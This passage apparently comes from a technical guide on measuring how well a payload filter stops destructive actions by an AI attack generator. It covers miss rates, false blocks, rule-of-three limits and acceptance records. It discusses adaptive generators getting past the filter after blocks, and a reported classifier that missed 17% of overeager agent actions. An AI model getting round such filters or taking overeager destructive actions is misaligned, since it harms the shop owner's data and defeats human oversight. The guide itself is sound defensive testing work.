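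The team should interpret "platform updates" broadly. NASA's *Incomplete software regression testing* lists updates to libraries, updates to other companies' components and new connections to other systems among the events that call for a new test. A new version of a payload filter's regular-expression engine could change what a rule matches even if nobody has edited the rule.

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage tool for testing AI agents, is meant for use after changes to prompts, models, tools, memory or approval steps. A new model won't change what the filter's rules match, but it may write different payloads or send them differently. The fixed tests won't reveal that, so the team should repeat the full run against the recorder whenever the generator's model, prompt or tools change. The team also needs to track model changes, which AR-019 in the OWASP standard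 covers, because a provider may update a model without changing its name.

The fixed tests are quick enough to repeat after every change. At one payload a second, all 330 take five and a half minutes. The full run can take hours and costs money for the model, so it makes sense to keep it for changes to the generator, its sending routes or the network.

OWASP SAMM, a guide to improving a company's software security, recommends an automated test for every bug that developers find and fix. If a reviewer discovers that the filter missed a deletion, the team should add that payload to the test suite before changing the rule and confirm that the test fails. It can then correct the rule and rerun all the tests, because a pattern broad enough to catch the missed deletion may also block customers' questions.

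## Measuring misses and false blocks

A filter can pass every functional test and still miss half of the destructive payloads that the generator writes. Whoever wrote the test examples knew the rules, so each harmful example contains words that a rule matches. These tests check whether each rule works as its author intended. To estimate a miss rate, the team needs destructive payloads chosen without regard to the rules.

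### An independent test set

The best source of test payloads is the generator. The team saves everything the generator sends during full runs against a recorder or a disposable staging copy, so the payloads take the forms it uses in practice.

The team can also give the owner's list of unacceptable effects to people who know the shop's software but haven't seen the rules, such as a database administrator, and ask for payloads that would cause each effect. They may remember a stored routine that clears old orders, which the generator hasn't found yet. The team should report these payloads separately, because they can reveal gaps in the filter, but only the generator's output shows how often the filter misses.

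The team labels each payload by its effect. It runs the payload on a disposable copy of the target application, compares the database, files and outgoing mail before and after, and restores the copy before the next test. A call to a routine with a harmless name is destructive if it empties the orders table. Stopping `DROP TABLE customers;` counts as a false block if the application would only display the text. Whoever labels doubtful cases shouldn't know what the filter decided.

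The team also sorts the destructive payloads into five classes of miss: direct commands in any form, other commands with the same effect, harmless commands aimed at the wrong object, harm assembled over several steps, and requests in ordinary language. The rate limit handles overload through volume, so the team leaves it out. When harm is assembled over several steps, the whole sequence counts as one test, and the filter catches it if it stops any step that the harm depends on.

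Collecting enough destructive payloads can take a long time. If one in 1,000 is destructive, the team needs about 300,000 payloads to find 300. Anthropic says its set of 52 overeager actions is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it. A red team can speed this up by giving the generator destructive objectives on a disposable copy, but it should keep those results separate too. A generator told to delete a table may word the deletion differently from one that goes too far by accident.

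### Three rates

Once the payloads have labels, the team can calculate three rates:

miss rate = destructive payloads passed ÷ all destructive payloads

false-block rate = acceptable payloads stopped ÷ all acceptable payloads

share of blocks that were correct = destructive payloads stopped ÷ all payloads stopped

Suppose a run produces 100,000 payloads, of which 100 are destructive. The filter catches 80 of those and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest:

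| | Stopped | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | about 500 | about 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | about 580 | about 99,420 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is 20% and the false-block rate is 0.5%, but only 80 of the 580 blocks, about 14%, were correct. Most blocks were false because there were 999 acceptable payloads for every destructive one.

If 1,000 of the 100,000 payloads were destructive, the same filter would make 800 correct blocks and 495 false ones, so 62% of its blocks would be correct. A red team can therefore learn little from a vendor's figure for the share of correct blocks unless its own generator produces destructive payloads about as often as the vendor's test set did.

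The team should also count blocks for each rule. Suppose a rule for the word "refund" caused 400 of the 500 false blocks and caught two destructive payloads that no other rule caught. Removing the rule would raise the share of blocks that are correct from 14% to 44%, and the miss rate from 20% to 22%. Whether to remove it depends on what the two payloads would have done.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The filter decides correctly on about 99.5% of payloads, but a filter that blocks nothing would score 99.9%.

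If the filter holds some payloads for approval, the team should count them separately. A held payload causes no harm while it waits, but the reviewer may approve it.

### When the filter misses nothing

If the filter catches all 60 destructive payloads in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. A filter that misses 5% of payloads has a 95% chance of catching each one, so the chance that it catches 60 in a row is:

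0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

That is unlikely but possible. If n tests produce no misses, the largest miss rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of that result is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* and describe 3/n as an upper limit at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The rule applies in the same way to 60 operations without an adverse event and 60 red-team tests without a miss.

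| Tests without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% (the rule is too rough for so few tests, so this is the exact figure) |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Statistical software may print a higher limit, about 6% instead of 5% for 60 tests with no misses. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range. With no misses, the range starts at zero and the true rate can't be below that, so the program's "95%" upper limit has 97.5% confidence.

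The rule gives a limit on the miss rate only if every test payload is destructive. In the example, the filter passed 99,420 payloads, 20 of them destructive. A reviewer who checked 300 of the passed payloads at random would find nothing destructive about 94% of the time. The rule would then give an upper limit of 1% on the share of *passed* payloads that are destructive, which would allow nearly 1,000 misses.

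### Five classes, 60 tests each

If the team divides 300 destructive payloads equally among the five classes, each class gets 60 tests. If the filter misses none of them, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1% for the whole set but 5% for each class. Lowering the limit to 1% for every class would take 1,500 tests in total.

Averaging the five limits would give 5% for the whole filter, which is too pessimistic because every class would have to be at its limit at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism in this way.

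The 1% figure assumes equal numbers of payloads from each class. If nearly all of the generator's destructive payloads are requests in ordinary language, the team should use the 5% limit for that class instead.

### Repeats and adaptation

The rule of three assumes that the test payloads are representative of what the generator will send and independent of one another. If a fuzzing tool makes 300 variants of one deletion, they are closer to one test than to 300, because a pattern that matches the text they share will catch them all. The team should group near-copies and take one payload from each group.

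An adaptive generator breaks both assumptions, because each payload depends on what happened to the last one and later attempts are more likely to get through. A 1% miss rate measured on first attempts may not hold for tenth attempts.

One remedy is to count whole runs instead of payloads. The team gives the generator a destructive objective on a disposable copy of the shop, with the filter, its feedback messages and the retry limit working as they would on the live one. A run counts as a miss if any destructive payload gets through. The generator must start each run with no memory of earlier ones. If 60 runs produce no miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 5% of runs, and it applies only to this version of the generator with these objectives.

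Since each run may take hours, teams will be tempted to draw conclusions from a few. Suppose the old filter let something destructive through in 12 of 300 runs, and a new filter in none of 40. The new filter is probably better, because a filter with the old one's observed miss rate of 4% would get through 40 runs without a miss only about 20% of the time. But a team that compares the upper limits on the miss rates to be cautious will keep the old filter, because its limit is about 6.4% and the new filter's is 7.2%.

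Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, give a general warning that using upper limits to be conservative may backfire when the figures go into a further decision. They recommend combining the test results with whatever else is known. For example, if the new filter is the old one with three rules added, the team has good reason to expect it to miss less.

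### The range around a reported 17%

The same caution applies when a test does find misses. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. A red team's classifier with the same true miss rate might let through anywhere from 9 to 30 of 100 destructive payloads.

That range is approximate, because the published percentages may average several runs. Repeating the test on the same 52 actions would reduce the variation in the classifier's answers, but it wouldn't add new kinds of action, so the range shouldn't be much narrower.

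Anthropic tuned the first stage of the classifier on its set of real overeager actions, apparently the same 52 it tested on. That could also make the final 17% look better than it would on new actions.

Anthropic's false-block rate is much more precise. Anthropic measured 0.4% on 10,000 actions, which gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5% if the actions are independent. Actions from the same session probably resemble each other, so the true range is somewhat wider.

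A red team can make the same mistake with its own test set. Once someone writes a rule to catch a payload from the set, that payload belongs in the functional suite and can no longer help estimate the miss rate. The team should hide part of the set from the rule writers until the rules are final.

### Log-only trials

To run a log-only trial of a new rule on real traffic, the team leaves the current filter blocking as usual and sends a copy of each payload to a second filter that contains the new rule. The second filter records its decisions but has no connection to the shop.

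At half a minute each, reviewing the 580 blocks in the 100,000-payload example would take about five hours, while reviewing the 99,420 passed payloads would take more than 800. A log-only trial is therefore a good way to measure false blocks, but finding misses with it is slow.

The trial can overstate the number of false blocks. Suppose the generator sends 40 variants of a version query and the new rule matches all of them. With the rule in force, the generator might have changed its approach after the first block and never sent the other 39. The team should count both the matched payloads and the attacks that the rule would have interrupted.

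### Weaknesses left unfound

The false-block rate doesn't measure how many weaknesses the filter makes the test miss, or how serious they are. Five hundred false blocks may hide no weaknesses if the generator finds another proof each time. Anthropic says that its coding agent usually retries once after a false block and finds another way. But an attack generator may have no other way if the rule stops the only kind of payload that proves a weakness, so a single false block may hide a serious one.

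The log-only trial gives a first estimate. For each weakness the generator confirmed, the team lists the payloads that proved it. The weakness counts as possibly lost if the new rule matches all of those payloads. If the rule matches only three out of eight, the generator would probably still have found the weakness.

To measure the loss directly, the team plants known weaknesses in a staging copy and runs the generator several times with the filter and several times without it. If the generator finds an average of 15 of 20 planted weaknesses without the filter and 13 with it, the filter makes it miss about two. One run of each kind isn't enough, because the generator may find different weaknesses each time even with the same settings.

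The report to the shop's owner should also cover weaknesses missed because of false blocks. OWASP's standard has a first-tier requirement called "Vulnerability Coverage Disclosure" (RP-008) and a second-tier one called "False Negative Rate Disclosure and Methodology" (RP-009). Both are reporting requirements, so "false negative" most likely means a weakness that the platform failed to find, rather than a destructive payload that its filter missed. False blocks can increase the number of these unfound weaknesses.

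### Severity

A miss rate gives an email to one employee the same weight as the deletion of the customer table. Suppose filter A misses 10 of 100 destructive payloads, and each missed payload sends one unwanted email that costs the shop £20 to deal with. Filter B misses only one of the 100, but that payload deletes a day's orders and costs the shop £50,000. Filter A's miss rate is ten times filter B's, but its misses cost the shop only £200 in total.

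The team can estimate the expected damage per run from each kind of effect by multiplying three numbers: how many payloads with that effect the generator sends in a run, the fraction of them the filter misses, and the damage one missed payload would do. The damage figures will be rough guesses, but the team can still use the estimates to decide where another 100 tests would be most useful.

The team should set limits on misses for irreversible effects before it sees the results. It might require no misses in 300 tests for deletions and accept a 10% miss rate for single emails. If it waits, it may be tempted to choose limits that the filter already meets.

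### The acceptance record

An acceptance record lists the filter the team tested, the generator they used and the errors the owner accepted. Open Security Architecture's draft design for AI-based threat detection calls for a similar baseline for every detection model in use, including its version, threshold settings and error rates at deployment. According to the draft, without this record there is no basis for noticing that a model has got worse.

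For the web shop, the record might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules version | Version 12, with a hash of the file and the version of the pattern-matching engine |
| Generator version | The exact model identifier, prompt, tools and transforms |
| Target | The shop's current release and the owner's list of unacceptable effects |
| Sample | 300 destructive payloads, 60 in each class, and 20,000 acceptable ones, with their sources and dates |
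| False blocks | 96 of 20,000 (0.48%); about 2 of 15 weaknesses lost |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the results, for which tests, and which changes require new measurements |

The results by class and the known gaps need a table of their own. These numbers are invented:

| Class | Misses in 60 tests | 95% limit or range | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands in any form | 0 | Up to 5% | Tested backup |
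| Other commands with the same effect | 9 | 8% to 26% | Narrower database permissions |
| Harmless command, wrong object | 21 | 24% to 48% | List of test orders |
| Harm over several steps | 48 | 68% to 88% | Human approval of the plan |
| Ordinary language | 54 | 80% to 95% | Classifier, and limits on the assistant's tools |

This filter missed 132 of the 300 payloads, or 44%, but that rate applies only to the test set. If 90% of the generator's destructive payloads were direct commands, 4% were other commands with the same effect, and each remaining class made up 2%, the filter would miss about 5%. The overall rate could be nearly double that if the true miss rate for direct commands were 5%.

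### When to measure again

Some changes affect only part of the record, so the team doesn't always have to repeat everything:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Rules, decoding or pattern-matching engine | Misses and false blocks on the stored payloads, including a sealed part of the set |
| Generator's model, prompt, tools or transforms | Everything, with a new sample of the generator's output |
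| Feedback messages or retry limit | The runs in which the generator adapts to blocks |
| The shop's software | Labels first, because the same payload may now have a different effect |
| The owner's list of unacceptable effects | Labels first, then the rates |

OWASP's requirement AR-019, "AI/ML Model Change Tracking and Drift Detection", covers changes of model and is a "must" in the second tier of its standard. The team tracks changes by recording which model produced each payload, and detects drift by looking for changes in the generator's behaviour, whether or not anyone has announced a new version.

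The standard gained an optional template for these records in May 2026. Its contributor, Hinotoi-agent (2026), says in *docs: add model and retention record templates* that it covers model changes, behaviour comparisons, any detected drift, reapproval decisions and rollback evidence. The behaviour comparison matters most for a payload filter, since a new version number alone doesn't show whether the payloads have changed.

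A team can check for drift by giving the generator the same objectives each month against the recorder. If the filter normally stops 58 of 10,000 payloads and this month stops 150, something has probably changed. Repeating the first run a few times shows how much the count normally varies. A steady count doesn't prove that nothing has changed, because a generator that switches from `DROP TABLE` to a stored routine may cause fewer blocks and more misses. The team should also label a sample of the new payloads by effect.

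*Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, part of OWASP's separate checklist for AI security, is stricter about timing. When a provider's model, version or routing (which model the provider sends a request to) changes, it calls for a new security evaluation before the system continues high-risk work. Attacking a live shop is high-risk work, so if the generator's model changes during a test, the team should pause until it has new measurements. OWASP's penetration-testing standard also has requirements for keeping the model's version fixed (TP-002) and telling customers about updates that affect behaviour (AR-018). Both are in the second tier, like AR-019.
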